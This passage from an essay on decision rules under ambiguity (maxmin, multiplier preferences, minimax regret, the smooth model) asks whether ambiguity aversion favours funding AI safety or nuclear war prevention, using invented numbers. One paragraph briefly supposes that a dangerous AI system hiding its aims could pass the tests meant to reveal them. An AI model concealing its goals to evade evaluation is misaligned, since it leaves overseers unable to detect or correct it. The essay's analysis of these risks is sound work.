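Here *R*(*p*, *q*) is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum, over all states, of *p*(*s*) × log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)), and it is zero when the two are identical. The parameter θ measures how much the chooser trusts her best guess. A higher θ puts a larger penalty on assignments far from that guess, so she stays closer to it.

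This looks like a compromise between expected value and maxmin, and one might expect it to raise the priority of AI risk somewhat. In the invented case it does nothing of the kind. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, explains that the rule is equivalent to maximising the expected value, under *q* alone, of −exp(−*v*/θ), where *v* is the value of the outcome. There are only two outcomes in the invented case, a world worth 1 and a world worth 0. If *q* gives the good one a probability *s*, the formula becomes

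−1 + *s* × (1 − exp(−1/θ)).

This rises with *s* for every value of θ. The rule therefore ranks programmes by the probability of survival under the reference model, as expected value does. If the sceptic's reference model gives 0.5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, she prefers nuclear work by two to one, however little she trusts those figures.

Her distrust makes her much more pessimistic. When θ is 0.25 and no extra work is done, the probability assignment that produces the minimum puts the total chance of catastrophe at about 45%, compared with 1.5% in her reference model. But it multiplies the probability of every bad state by the same factor. The chance that AI alone destroys the world rises from about 0.5% to 15%, and the chance that nuclear war alone does rises from about 1% to 30%. Nuclear war is therefore still twice as likely as AI to be the catastrophe that the work could prevent.

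The exponential function is the same as in the smooth model, with 1/θ as the degree of aversion, but here it applies to final outcomes. In the smooth model it applies to the expected value under each theory, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Since there are only two final outcomes, curving the function cannot change their order or the ranking of chances to get the better one. If partial catastrophes were included, there would be more than two outcomes, and θ could affect the ranking.

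Relative entropy also applies a uniform penalty to doubts about the nuclear and AI figures, which leaves out the belief that the nuclear figure is better grounded. Strzalecki's version can treat the two differently, because it lets an option yield a lottery with known odds in each state and does not distort those odds. Suppose the sceptic treats the nuclear 1% as a known chance and doubts only her 0.5% for AI. At a θ of 0.25, the minimum then falls at an AI probability of about 21%, and AI work comes first by roughly 6.5 to one. An ordinary expected-value maximiser who put the AI probability at 21% would give AI work a larger lead, but this rule calculates a separate minimum for each programme. Nuclear work stays first as long as θ is above about 0.78.

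So a chooser's doubts about the probabilities are a reason to move money from nuclear war to AI only if they doubt the AI estimate more than the nuclear one.

### Minimax regret

Savage suggested the minimax regret rule in 1951, when he was discussing Wald's work on statistical decisions. The regret of an option, under a given probability assignment, is the expected value of the best available option minus the expected value of the one chosen. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest:

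choose *f* to minimise the maximum, over every *p* in *C*, of [best expected value available under *p* − expected value of *f* under *p*].

The chooser may divide the unit of effort between the two programmes, so let *x* be the share that goes to AI. If AI catastrophe is more likely, she should have given AI everything, and she loses *a* − *n* for each unit of effort that went to nuclear work, so her regret is (1 − *x*)(*a* − *n*). If nuclear catastrophe is more likely, her regret is *x*(*n* − *a*). These expressions ignore a tiny interaction between the two programmes.

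Using the ranges in the invented case, *a* − *n* is at most 0.9 − 0.005, or 0.895, and *n* − *a* is at most 0.02 − 0.001, or 0.019. The largest regret is therefore the greater of 0.895(1 − *x*) and 0.019*x*. Giving more to AI lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the best choice of *x* makes them equal:

0.895(1 − *x*) = 0.019*x*, which gives *x* = 0.895/0.914, or about 98%.

Maxmin would give the whole budget to AI, but the regret rule splits it, because regret depends on what the chooser could have done instead. An all-AI budget causes the most regret if AI turns out to be nearly harmless, and an all-nuclear budget causes the most if AI is very dangerous. Splitting the budget limits the regret in both cases.

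The hedge makes little difference here, since giving 2% to nuclear work lowers the largest possible regret only from 0.019 to 0.0186. The hedge is larger when the ranges are close. If the top of the AI range is 3%, the rule gives AI about 57% of the budget. This may be the closest thing to a formal defence of the common habit of funding a little of everything, though it applies only when one person decides how to divide the budget.

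Minimax regret has a well-known defect: adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. If the top of the AI range stays at 3% and the funder must put everything into one programme, the largest regret is 0.019 for AI work and 0.025 for nuclear work, so AI work ranks first. Suppose there is also a third programme, which removes 3% of the nuclear risk but increases the AI risk by 3%. Its largest regret is 0.105, so it ranks last. But it would do very well if nuclear risk were high and AI risk low, and measuring the other programmes against it in that case raises the largest regret to 0.056 for AI work but only 0.037 for nuclear work. Nuclear work now ranks first.

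### The rules compared

All of these rules produce a recommendation, but rules that only exclude options may leave AI work and nuclear work unranked. Maximality, for example, excludes an option only if some rival beats it under every probability assignment in the credal set.

In the table, "the ranges" are 0.1% to 90% for AI and 0.5% to 2% for nuclear war, and "the single estimates" are 0.5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war.

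| Rule | Inputs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The single estimates | Nuclear first, 2 to 1 |
| Maxmin | The ranges | AI first, 441 to 1 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.5 | The ranges | AI first, 126 to 1 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.1 | The ranges | AI first, 19 to 1 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha below 0.45% | The ranges | Nuclear first, by at most 5 to 1 |
| Smooth model, degree 4 | AI risk 0.2% (weight 0.8) or 50% (weight 0.2); nuclear risk known to be 1% | AI first, 47 to 1 (11 to 1 without ambiguity aversion) |
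| Smooth model, degree 4 | The same, but with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 | AI first, 3.7 to 1 (nuclear first, 1.4 to 1, without ambiguity aversion) |
| Multiplier rule, any θ | The single estimates, both equally in doubt | Nuclear first, 2 to 1 |
| Multiplier rule, θ = 0.25 | The single estimates, with only the AI figure in doubt | AI first, 6.5 to 1 |
| Minimax regret | The ranges | 98% of the budget to AI, 2% to nuclear |

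## What if the effect of the work is ambiguous too?

The calculations so far assume everyone is sure that a unit of effort removes 1% of the risk it is spent on. Real funders can't be sure of this. Doubt about what the work achieves makes it less attractive to an ambiguity-averse person, and can put nuclear work ahead of AI work. In the invented case, though, the doubt must be severe enough that, at the pessimistic end of the range, a unit of AI work has less than about 1/441 of its normal effect, has no effect, or does harm.

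### A known danger and an uncertain remedy

In a model by the philosopher Lara Buchak, ambiguity aversion counts against work on catastrophic risks. The world is worth −100 if a massively bad event happens, such as a nuclear war, 100 if a massively good one happens, such as the settlement of other galaxies, and 0 if neither does. Buchak calls a programme that makes the bad event less likely *existential insurance*. Lowering the event's probability by *e* adds 100*e* to the world's expected value, or 1 if *e* is 0.01. A *steady increase programme*, such as giving out bednets, also adds 1 on average, by making ordinary life slightly better. A donor who maximises expected value is therefore indifferent between the two.

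Buchak then makes the effect of the insurance ambiguous. It now lowers the probability of the bad event by somewhere between 0.01 − *s* and 0.01 + *s*, where *s* is at most 0.01. The insurance adds between 1 − 100*s* and 1 + 100*s*, while the steady programme still adds exactly 1. Under the alpha-maxmin rule, with alpha as the weight on the lowest value, the insurance adds

α(1 − 100*s*) + (1 − α)(1 + 100*s*) = 1 + 100*s*(1 − 2α).

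This is below 1 whenever alpha is above 0.5. With *s* at 0.005 and alpha at 0.75, for example, it is 0.75. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore funds the steady programme. (Buchak attaches alpha to the highest value, so her numbers run the other way, but the result is the same.)

Aversion to *risk* has a different effect. In Buchak's theory, a risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when she knows all the probabilities. She prefers insurance to the steady programme because insurance helps in the worst states of the world. Her last choice is a programme that raises the chance of the massively good event. A donor who dislikes both risk and ambiguity may rank these options either way, depending on which she dislikes more.

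One of Buchak's examples of existential insurance is a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. Nuclear work and AI work are therefore both on the ambiguous side of her comparison, and the model does not by itself support the discounting view. If two insurance programmes have the same average effect, an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the one whose effect has the narrower range, but she needs a further reason to think that this is the nuclear one.

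The result also depends on what is ambiguous. In Buchak's model the bad event has a single probability, and only the effect of the programme is in doubt. The table compares this with a version in which the danger is ambiguous and the insurance removes a tenth of it. For simplicity, the table leaves out the good event and assumes the steady programme always adds 1.

| | Expected value with no programme | With insurance | With the steady programme |
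|---|---|---|---|
| Risk known to be 10%; insurance removes 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points | −10 | −9.5 to −8.5 | −9 |
| Risk between 5% and 15%; insurance removes a tenth of it | −15 to −5 | −13.5 to −4.5 | −14 to −4 |

The insurance adds between 0.5 and 1.5 in both versions, yet the maxmin rule favours the steady programme when the risk is known (−9 against −9.5) and the insurance when the risk is ambiguous (−13.5 against −14). With a known risk, the insurance brings ambiguity into a situation that had none. With an ambiguous risk, it does most good where the danger is greatest, so it reduces the spread of expected values from 10 to 9. (Someone who looked only at the gain from her own donation would see the same range both times.)

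Doctors face a similar choice. In *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt used the smooth model and found that ambiguity about the diagnosis makes an ambiguity-averse doctor more willing to treat, while ambiguity about the effects of the treatment makes her less willing. A companion note, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, extends the results to the maxmin and alpha-maxmin rules.

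Vaccination only partly fits this pattern. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Personal Vaccination Decisions*, Courbage and Peter (2021) used the alpha-maxmin rule and found that doubts about a vaccine's efficacy or side effects always make ambiguity-averse people less likely to take it. Doubts about the chance of falling ill can make them either more or less likely to get vaccinated. In the model, the vaccine lowers that chance by a fixed amount, however high it is. The chance of illness therefore matters only because side effects may be harder or easier for a sick person to bear than for a healthy one.

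### Unnecessary work and insufficient work

Preventive work can be wasted because the disaster was never going to happen, or because it happens anyway. An online essay examines these possibilities separately, starting from *Long-termism for risk averse altruists*, an unpublished paper by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Mogensen asks whether risk aversion should make altruists more or less willing to work for the long-run future, and the essay extends his question to ambiguity aversion. In its example, an altruist chooses between trying to prevent an existential catastrophe and a local project with a small but certain benefit. A good future is worth 100 and the local project adds 1.

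Suppose first that her work would be *sufficient* to prevent the catastrophe but perhaps unnecessary, because the catastrophe might not happen even without it.

| | Catastrophe would otherwise happen | Catastrophe would not happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Local project | 1 | 101 |
| Prevention | 100 | 100 |

Now suppose that prevention is *necessary* but perhaps insufficient. Without it the catastrophe is certain, and with it the catastrophe may still happen.

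| | Prevention would succeed | Prevention would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Local project | 1 | 1 |
| Prevention | 100 | 0 |

If she has no idea of the probabilities and follows the maxmin rule, she chooses prevention when it is sufficient, because it guarantees 100 and the local project could leave the world with 1. When prevention is necessary but not sufficient, she chooses the local project, because it guarantees 1 and prevention could leave the world with nothing.

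The contrast remains when she knows something about the probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that prevention makes the difference between catastrophe and a good future. When prevention is sufficient, it is worth 100 and the local project is worth 101 − 100*q*. When prevention is necessary, it is worth 100*q* and the local project is worth 1. An expected-value maximiser chooses prevention in both situations if *q* is above 1%.

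The maxmin rule uses opposite ends of the range for *q* depending on whether prevention is sufficient or necessary. Suppose *q* ranges from 0.1% to 20%. If prevention is sufficient, the worst case for the local project is a *q* of 20%, where the world is worth 81, so she chooses prevention. If prevention is necessary, the worst case for prevention is a *q* of 0.1%, where prevention is worth 0.1, so she chooses the local project.

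The essay argues that people can more plausibly be sure that prevention work is necessary to avoid a catastrophe than that it is sufficient, and concludes that ambiguity aversion would then count against prevention work. But being sure that the work is necessary means being sure that a catastrophe will happen without it. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI go down to nearly zero, and nobody thinks nuclear war is certain either.

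A funder has to allow for both kinds of waste, and the essay's more general table does so with three cases: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it happens only if she neglects prevention, or it doesn't happen either way. With the same payoffs, the lowest expected value of prevention is 100 times the lowest chance of survival with the work, and the lowest expected value of the local project is 1 plus 100 times the lowest chance of survival without it. The maxmin rule therefore favours prevention if the work raises the *lowest* admitted chance of survival by more than one percentage point.

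AI safety work resembles the sufficient case to a sceptic, who thinks it is probably unnecessary, and the necessary case to a pessimist, who thinks it may well fail. The maxmin rule gives much more weight to the pessimist's doubts because she expects the worst outcome.

On the invented figures, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is at most 2%, so nuclear work is usually unnecessary. It may also be insufficient when it is needed. A treaty campaign's success depends on governments, and nobody can count the wars that a treaty or a hotline has prevented. A funder can learn something about how often deterrence fails from eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons, but much less about what her next million dollars would do.

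### A general test

A result by Alary and colleagues covers most of these examples. They consider someone who follows the smooth model and must decide how much effort to make. They start with the amount she would choose without ambiguity aversion, and rank the probability assignments by how well things look at that amount. Ambiguity aversion makes her do more if a little more effort does more good the worse things look, and less if it does less good the worse things look.

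The proof is short.

1. At the amount she would choose without ambiguity aversion, the net gain from a little more effort averages zero across the assignments. The gain is positive under some and negative under others.
2. Ambiguity aversion makes her give more weight to gains and losses under the assignments where things look bad.
3. If the net gain is larger under those assignments, the new weights make its average positive, so she increases her effort. If it is smaller under them, the average becomes negative and she does less.

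Alary and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary, in the sense that if any two assignments break the pattern, one can choose weights for them that reverse the result. (They assume that returns to effort diminish enough for this calculation to find the best amount.)

For a funder with a fixed budget, the "effort" can be the share that goes to AI work. The net gain from moving a unit from nuclear work to AI work is *a* − *n*, as before. With nuclear risk held at 1%, a higher AI risk makes the outlook worse and the net gain larger, so ambiguity aversion favours giving more to AI work.

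If AI work becomes less effective as the danger grows, ambiguity aversion may push the funder in the opposite direction. Suppose the funder considers two theories. In the first, AI risk is 10% and a unit of work has its normal effect. In the second, AI risk is 90% and a unit of work has a twentieth of that effect.

| | Gain from AI work | Gain from nuclear work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk 10%, normal effect | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
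| AI risk 90%, a twentieth of the normal effect | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.044 |

Moving a unit to AI does less good under the worse theory, so ambiguity aversion makes the move less attractive. But AI work still ranks first under both theories, so it ranks first whatever weights she gives them. The test shows whether ambiguity aversion makes the move more or less attractive, but the effect may be too small to change the ranking.

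### The cost to the payer

Alary and colleagues also have a result that seems to tell against all preventive work. They found that ambiguity aversion can reduce what people spend on *self-protection*, which means paying to make a loss less likely. (It increases what they spend on insurance and on making the loss smaller, at least in the ordinary case where the loss leaves them worse off.)

In the simplest version, a payment lowers the probability of a loss by the same amount under every probability assignment, so its benefit is not ambiguous. The payer gives up the money whether or not the loss happens, but she misses it more if it does, because she is then poorer. Ambiguity aversion raises her effective probability of being poor, so the payment seems more expensive.

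For someone with wealth *w* who may lose *L*, the most she will pay per unit of probability removed is

[*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − *L*)] / [*p* × *u*′(*w* − *L*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)],

where *u* is the value she places on wealth, *u*′ is the value of one more dollar, and *p* is her effective probability of the loss. The top line is the benefit of avoiding the loss, and *p* appears only in the cost underneath. Suppose she has $100,000, might lose half of it, and values wealth by its logarithm. If her effective probability is 10%, she will pay about $630 to remove one percentage point of risk. If ambiguity aversion raises it to 30%, she will pay only about $533.

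The results of at least one experiment fit this prediction. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) found that subjects who could not buy insurance invested more in precaution when they knew the probability of a loss than when it was ambiguous. However, the results do not show that the value of money after a loss was the reason, and the subjects were protecting themselves rather than ranking two public dangers.

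This cost cannot affect which programme ranks first when someone divides a fixed budget, because a dollar spent on either AI or nuclear war is the same loss to the payer under every probability assignment. It may still affect how large the budget should be. Even then, the argument depends on a dollar being worth more after the disaster, which is false if nobody survives to spend it. If a dollar is worth nothing after the disaster, the cost in the formula falls as *p* rises, and ambiguity aversion makes the payer willing to spend more.

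Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, had found that aversion raises spending even when the loss leaves the payer alive and poorer, assuming that effort cuts the probability of a loss by the same proportion under every assignment. Alary and colleagues explain that the two results are consistent, because a proportional cut removes more probability where the risk is high, and this outweighs the extra cost. They also consider effort that removes *less* probability where the risk is high. In that case, the smaller benefit and the extra cost both lead an ambiguity-averse payer to spend less.

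Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, avoids the complication by having people make the effort in advance. His example is a young person who takes up sport to avoid a heart attack in old age. She makes the effort now, whatever happens later, so ambiguity about her future health affects only the benefit. If the effort removes a fixed amount of risk, someone with constant ambiguity aversion or someone who follows the maxmin rule does as much as someone with no ambiguity aversion. If it removes a fixed proportion, ambiguity aversion makes her do more. If her ambiguity aversion weakens as her prospects improve, she does more in both cases.

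Berger thinks the least plausible case is the one in which effort works less well where the risk is higher. He may be right about sport and heart disease, but a pessimist who puts AI risk at 90% because the problem looks so hard has the same reason to expect little from an additional unit of research.

### How much of its effect can AI work lose?

Suppose a unit of AI work removes *k*% of the AI risk instead of 1%, so *k* is the share of its normal effect that remains. If any value of *k* in the credal set can go with any level of risk, the worst case combines the lowest *k* with the highest risks. The gain from AI work under the maxmin rule is then 0.882 times the lowest *k*, where 0.882 is the highest AI risk times the chance of no nuclear catastrophe. Nuclear work at its normal effect gains 0.002, so AI work falls behind only when the lowest *k* is below 1/441.

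The required share is much larger when the top of the AI range is lower, or when a unit normally removes a fixed amount of probability from either risk instead of a fixed proportion.

| Highest AI probability admitted | Share of its effect that AI work must keep, if units normally remove 1% of the risk | Same, if units normally remove a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 92% |
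| 50% | 2% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 10% |

Someone who allows for an AI risk of up to 90%, and thinks the work reduces that risk by a proportion, can be extremely doubtful about the work and still rank it first. Even if she believes that almost none of the 90% can be reduced, a unit of AI work does as much good as a unit of nuclear work as long as about 0.2 percentage points respond to it in the normal way. Someone who allows for at most 10%, and thinks the work reduces the risk by a fixed amount, has almost no such margin, and ordinary doubts about AI safety research would be enough to change her ranking.

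Because the maxmin rule uses expected values, a chance of failure lowers *k* but does not make it zero. A committee member who thinks the research has a 99% chance of achieving nothing and a 1% chance of its normal effect has a *k* of 1/100, and on her figures AI work still leads by more than four to one. A pessimist would have to be more than 99% sure that AI work is useless to put nuclear work first.

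The maxmin ranking also depends on who doubts the research. A sceptic may think that AI risk is 0.1% and that AI safety research is a complete waste of money, but her low *k* has no effect on the ranking if it is never paired with a high estimate of the risk. Someone who shares her view of the research but thinks the risk is high could reverse the ranking.

Under softer rules, AI work must keep more of its effect to come first, but not much more. With alpha at 0.5, and the work at its normal effect in the best case, it must keep about 1/147 of its effect in the worst case. For the smooth model, take the earlier example where AI risk is either 0.2% or 50%, the 50% theory has a weight of 0.2, and nuclear risk is 1%. Suppose the work keeps its full effect on the low-risk theory. Without ambiguity aversion, AI work then comes first if it keeps at least 7.5% of its effect on the high-risk theory.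 At a degree of aversion of 4, it needs to keep only about 1.9%. Ambiguity aversion lets AI work come first with a smaller effect in this example because it gives more weight to the theory on which there is a large risk to reduce.

In the smooth model, ambiguity aversion hardly affects how a funder should treat doubts about effectiveness that are independent of the level of risk. A single unit changes the expected value of the world very slightly, so uncertainty about its effect barely changes how good or bad things look. A small funder can therefore more or less use the average effect. If she thinks the AI work is equally likely to have its normal effect or none, she halves its value, and AI's lead at a degree of 4 falls from 47:1 to about 23:1.

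### Reasons to expect failure where the danger is greatest

There are good reasons to think *k* would be low in the worst cases. Researchers can test their methods only on the systems they have, and a method that works on those may fail on one capable enough to be dangerous. A system that concealed its aims might pass the tests meant to reveal them. If developers are racing, the least careful one may cause the catastrophe, and research that only careful developers use would not stop it. Each of these problems would make catastrophe more likely and the research less useful.

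They don't usually justify a *k* of zero, though. Someone may think a dangerous system would very likely pass every test, but it is much harder to be sure that no further research could improve the tests. Even if a race makes most technical work irrelevant, work on slowing the race or getting careless developers to adopt better methods may still have some value.

Pessimism might also reduce the value of work that succeeds. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports philosopher David Thorstad's view that pessimistic warnings about AI may undercut the case for making risk reduction a priority. This could happen if the danger returns. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. If nobody does anything, the expected value of the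 future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Work that removes a share *f* of this century's risk, but does not change the risk in later centuries, adds *f* × *v*. This gain does not depend on *r*, because a higher *r* means that the work removes more risk now but also that there is less of a future to save.

By Alary and colleagues' test, ambiguity about a risk of this kind is no reason to do more about it. This matters more for choosing between existential risk work and bednets than for ranking AI against nuclear war, because surviving this century is worth the same whichever catastrophe the work prevented. A dangerous future reduces the gains from both programmes in the same proportion, so the 441-to-one result doesn't change.

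### Work that backfires

More seriously, AI safety work could increase the risk. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, and so more profitable, which could bring in money for more capable systems sooner. Safety tests could reassure a government that would otherwise have stepped in. If a unit of work directly removes 1% of the AI risk but adds 1.1% by speeding up development, its *k* is −0.1.

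This doubt is likely to be strongest at the pessimistic end. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is 90% likely because development is going too fast will naturally oppose anything that speeds it up, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will see little harm in speeding it up.

If a pessimist at 90% has a *k* of −0.1, the lowest expected value of AI work is 9.712. Doing nothing has a lowest expected value of 9.800, so the maxmin rule ranks leaving the money unspent above giving it to AI safety. One such committee member is enough to produce this ranking, however implausible the others find her view. The smooth model is less sensitive to such views. If the funder gives a weight of 0.01 to the theory that the work does as much harm as it normally does good, whatever the level of risk, the average *k* falls only from 1 to 0.98.

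A funder can partly avoid this problem by choosing among AI projects. Training a model to be a more obedient assistant may bring it to market sooner. Studying how to detect deception, or helping governments agree on limits, seems less likely to do so, although either could still do harm. A follower of the maxmin rule should look for projects expected to do a little good even under the most pessimistic probability distributions in her credal set, and she should accept a much smaller average effect to get them.

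### The same doubts about nuclear work

The same test applies to nuclear work. It may have no effect because governments ignore it, and it can also do harm. Cutting one country's arsenal might weaken deterrence, and missile defences might lead a rival to build more missiles or fire them earlier in a crisis. Experts on the history of nuclear weapons still disagree about whether disarmament makes war less likely.

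The table applies the maxmin rule to different assumptions about both programmes, with AI risk up to 90% and nuclear risk up to 2%. It shows the effects at the worst assignment, and "normal" means that a unit removes 1% of the risk.

| Lowest effect of AI work | Lowest effect of nuclear work | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | AI first, 441 to 1 |
| 1/100 of normal | Normal | AI first, 4.4 to 1 |
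| 1/1,000 of normal | Normal | Nuclear first, 2.3 to 1 |
| 1/1,000 of normal | 1/10 of normal | AI first, 4.4 to 1 |
| None | Normal | Nuclear first; AI work ties with doing nothing |
| None | None | All tie |
| Raises the risk by 0.1% | Raises the risk by 0.1% | Doing nothing first, then nuclear, then AI |

Doubts about the effect of nuclear work make the ranking more favourable to AI, as long as both programmes are expected to do some good. If nuclear work has only a tenth of its normal effect, AI work still ranks first unless its effect falls below 1/4,410 of normal.

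When both programmes might do harm, interfering with the larger risk is more dangerous. Raising a 90% AI risk by a thousandth of itself lowers the world's expected value by 0.088, while raising a 2% nuclear risk by a thousandth of itself lowers it by only 0.0002. The factor of 441 that favoured AI work when it was sure to help now counts against it.

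## Does the aversion attach to the state of the world or to the difference one makes?

A person can dislike ambiguity about how well the world goes, or about how much good her own work does. In the invented case, someone with the first attitude would rank AI work far above nuclear work, while someone with the second could rank nuclear work first. The discounting view depends on the second attitude. Several philosophers argue that this attitude does not suit someone who aims to make the world better, but their argument is weaker than the one they give against risk aversion about the difference one makes.

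### Two things to be averse to

*Whole-outcome ambiguity aversion* is aversion to ambiguity about how well the world goes overall. *Difference-making ambiguity aversion* is aversion to ambiguity about how much one's own action improves the world.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the distinction with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose you already hold a ticket that pays $100 if the ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. You can now add a ticket that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, either from the 50/50 urn or in the same draw from the unknown urn. If the probability of red in the unknown urn ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, as before, the expected values are as follows.

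| Added ticket | Expected value of the added ticket | Expected value of both tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Black from the 50/50 urn | $50 | $80 to $120 |
| Black from the unknown urn | $30 to $70 | $100 |

If you dislike ambiguity about your total winnings, you should add the ticket on the unknown urn, because you then win $100 whatever colour comes up. You should choose the 50/50 urn instead if you dislike ambiguity about what the added ticket contributes. For a philanthropist, the ticket already in hand corresponds to the state of the world without her help.

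In symbols, let *U*ₚ(*f*) be the expected value of the world under the probability assignment *p* if she chooses option *f*, and let *U*ₚ(0) be its expected value if she does nothing. The maxmin rule then has two versions:

- whole-outcome: choose *f* to maximise the minimum, over every *p* in the credal set, of *U*ₚ(*f*);
- difference-making: choose *f* to maximise the minimum, over every *p* in the credal set, of [*U*ₚ(*f*) − *U*ₚ(0)].

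Someone with a single probability assignment ranks the options the same way on both approaches, because she subtracts the same number from every option's value. With several assignments, *U*ₚ(0) varies between them, and subtracting it can change which assignment counts as the worst.

### Opposite rankings of AI and nuclear work

In the invented case, the whole-outcome version of ambiguity aversion is the rule that ranked AI work first by 441 to one, using the pessimist's figures of 90% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. A funder who applies the aversion to the difference she makes instead uses the figures under which her work achieves least. These are the sceptic's figures, because a proportional cut in risk removes least when the risk is lowest.

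Suppose she evaluates each programme while ignoring the other catastrophe. AI work then adds at least 100 × 1% × 0.1%, or 0.001, to the expected value of the world. Nuclear work adds at least 100 × 1% × 0.5%, or 0.005. Nuclear work now ranks first by five to one, although her credal set and extreme caution are the same as when AI work ranked first.

The order changes again if she accounts for the other catastrophe. Preventing a nuclear war does little for humanity's survival if AI destroys the world anyway, so the smallest difference nuclear work can make falls to 0.0005, when nuclear risk is 0.5% and AI risk is 90%. The difference AI work makes barely shrinks, because the chance of avoiding nuclear catastrophe is at least 98%.

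| | Smallest difference, ignoring the other catastrophe | Smallest difference, allowing for it | Lowest expected value of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 10.682 |
| Nuclear work | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 9.802 |
| Ranking | Nuclear first, 5 to 1 | AI first, about 2 to 1 | AI first |

This last reversal is only an illustration, and it holds only if the value at stake is long-term survival. Preventing a nuclear war this year would spare people who might live for decades before any AI catastrophe. A funder who counts those decades shouldn't discount the benefit by 90%. The reversal also fails, and nuclear work stays first, if the highest probability of AI catastrophe she admits is below about 80%.

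It also disappears if she can split the money. Giving 0.5% of the unit to AI and 99.5% to nuclear work makes a difference of at least 0.00498, about five times the minimum for AI work alone. In the 90% case, the small AI grant does enough good to make up for the wasted nuclear work. In the sceptic's case, nearly all the money still goes to the larger risk. Someone who follows the difference-making version with a divisible budget therefore gives almost everything to nuclear work, while someone who follows the whole-outcome version gives everything to AI.

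These results depend on how extreme the maxmin rule is. Under the alpha-maxmin rule, and ignoring the other catastrophe for simplicity, nuclear work scores higher only if alpha is above 99.5%. With any lower alpha, the chance that AI work removes a large part of a 90% risk outweighs the sceptic's doubts. If the range for AI risk stops at 3%, nuclear work scores higher whenever alpha is above about 71%, a less unusual degree of aversion. Difference-making ambiguity aversion therefore supports the discounting view most when the high estimates of AI risk have already been set aside.

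The comparison also depends on how the work reduces risk. If every unit removes a fixed amount of probability, the two programmes tie when she ignores the other catastrophe, and AI work leads by 9.8 to one when she allows for it.

### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

Greaves and MacAskill use this distinction to answer the objection that an ambiguity-averse donor should buy bednets instead of funding work on extinction risk. The objection succeeds only if she is averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes. They think an ambiguity-averse altruist should instead be averse to ambiguity about the state of the world, and they see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, would increase that ambiguity.

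Much of this reply applies to a choice between AI and nuclear work. The discounting view also favours the bet with better-known odds, so it too depends on difference-making aversion. The invented case supports the reply more strongly than necessary. With no extra work, the expected value of the world runs from 9.8 to about 99.4. A unit of AI work narrows that range by 0.88, because it helps most where the outlook is worst. Nuclear work has the better-known effect, but because it helps most where AI is not a threat, a unit of it widens the range by 0.003 and so makes the world's prospects slightly more ambiguous.

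That result assumes that AI work is as effective as usual when the danger is greatest. If the work might backfire in those cases, it could make the prospects more ambiguous, and a funder who is averse to ambiguity in the whole outcome would have a reason to avoid it. Greaves and MacAskill's reply allows for that possibility.

The contrast with bednets carries over much less well to the comparison between AI risk and nuclear war. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) group nuclear war with biotechnology and advanced AI as man-made dangers where the effect of prevention is often largely guesswork. They make an exception for asteroids, where the evidence constrains cost-effectiveness estimates fairly well. A funder who wanted a well-understood effect on extinction risk would have a better reason to move her money to asteroids than to nuclear war.

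Funding bednets might not spare her much ambiguity either. Greaves and colleagues note that near-term aid has extremely ambiguous effects on the far future, at least as ambiguous as those of work to prevent extinction. Bednets look unambiguous only to a donor who leaves these effects out.

### Hedging one's own contribution

Greaves and colleagues use an election to show how the two attitudes lead to different behaviour. Before the vote, Catalina can build relationships with either of two parties. Afterwards, she will be able to improve the country in proportion to how well she knows the winning party. The probabilities are ambiguous, and the two parties look equally likely to win.

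To use invented numbers, suppose each party's chance of winning is between 30% and 70%. The country will be worth 50 if party A wins and 100 if party B wins. Catalina adds 10 if she has spent all her effort on the winner, or 5 if she has split it between the parties.

| Catalina's effort | Her expected contribution | Lowest expected value of the country |
|---|---|---|
| All on party A | 3 to 7 | 72 |
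| All on party B | 3 to 7 | 68 |
| Split equally | 5 | 70 |

If she dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution, she splits her effort and can count on adding 5. If she instead dislikes ambiguity about how the country fares, she puts everything into party A, because that does the most good if the worse government wins. An AI-focused funder who dislikes ambiguity about the whole outcome likewise concentrates on the possibility in which the world most needs help, and accepts that her effort may turn out to have been unnecessary.

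The election example does not show that hedging is a mistake, since Catalina might reasonably want to be sure of contributing something. Greaves and colleagues need a further argument to show that this wish conflicts with *benevolence*. They take pure benevolence to be preferring one option to another exactly when it is better.

### Collective defeat

Their argument concerns what happens when several people have difference-making preferences. Two donors each choose one of Ellsberg's urns to bet on, and someone draws one ball from each urn. One donor wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from his is red. A winning bet on the 50/50 urn saves 10 lives, while a winning bet on the unknown urn does good equivalent to saving 10.5.

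Suppose both donors think the probability of black in the unknown urn lies between 40% and 60%. A bet on the 50/50 urn then saves 5 lives on average, while a bet on the unknown urn saves between 4.2 and 6.3. Under the alpha-maxmin rule, each donor prefers the 50/50 urn if alpha is above 0.62.

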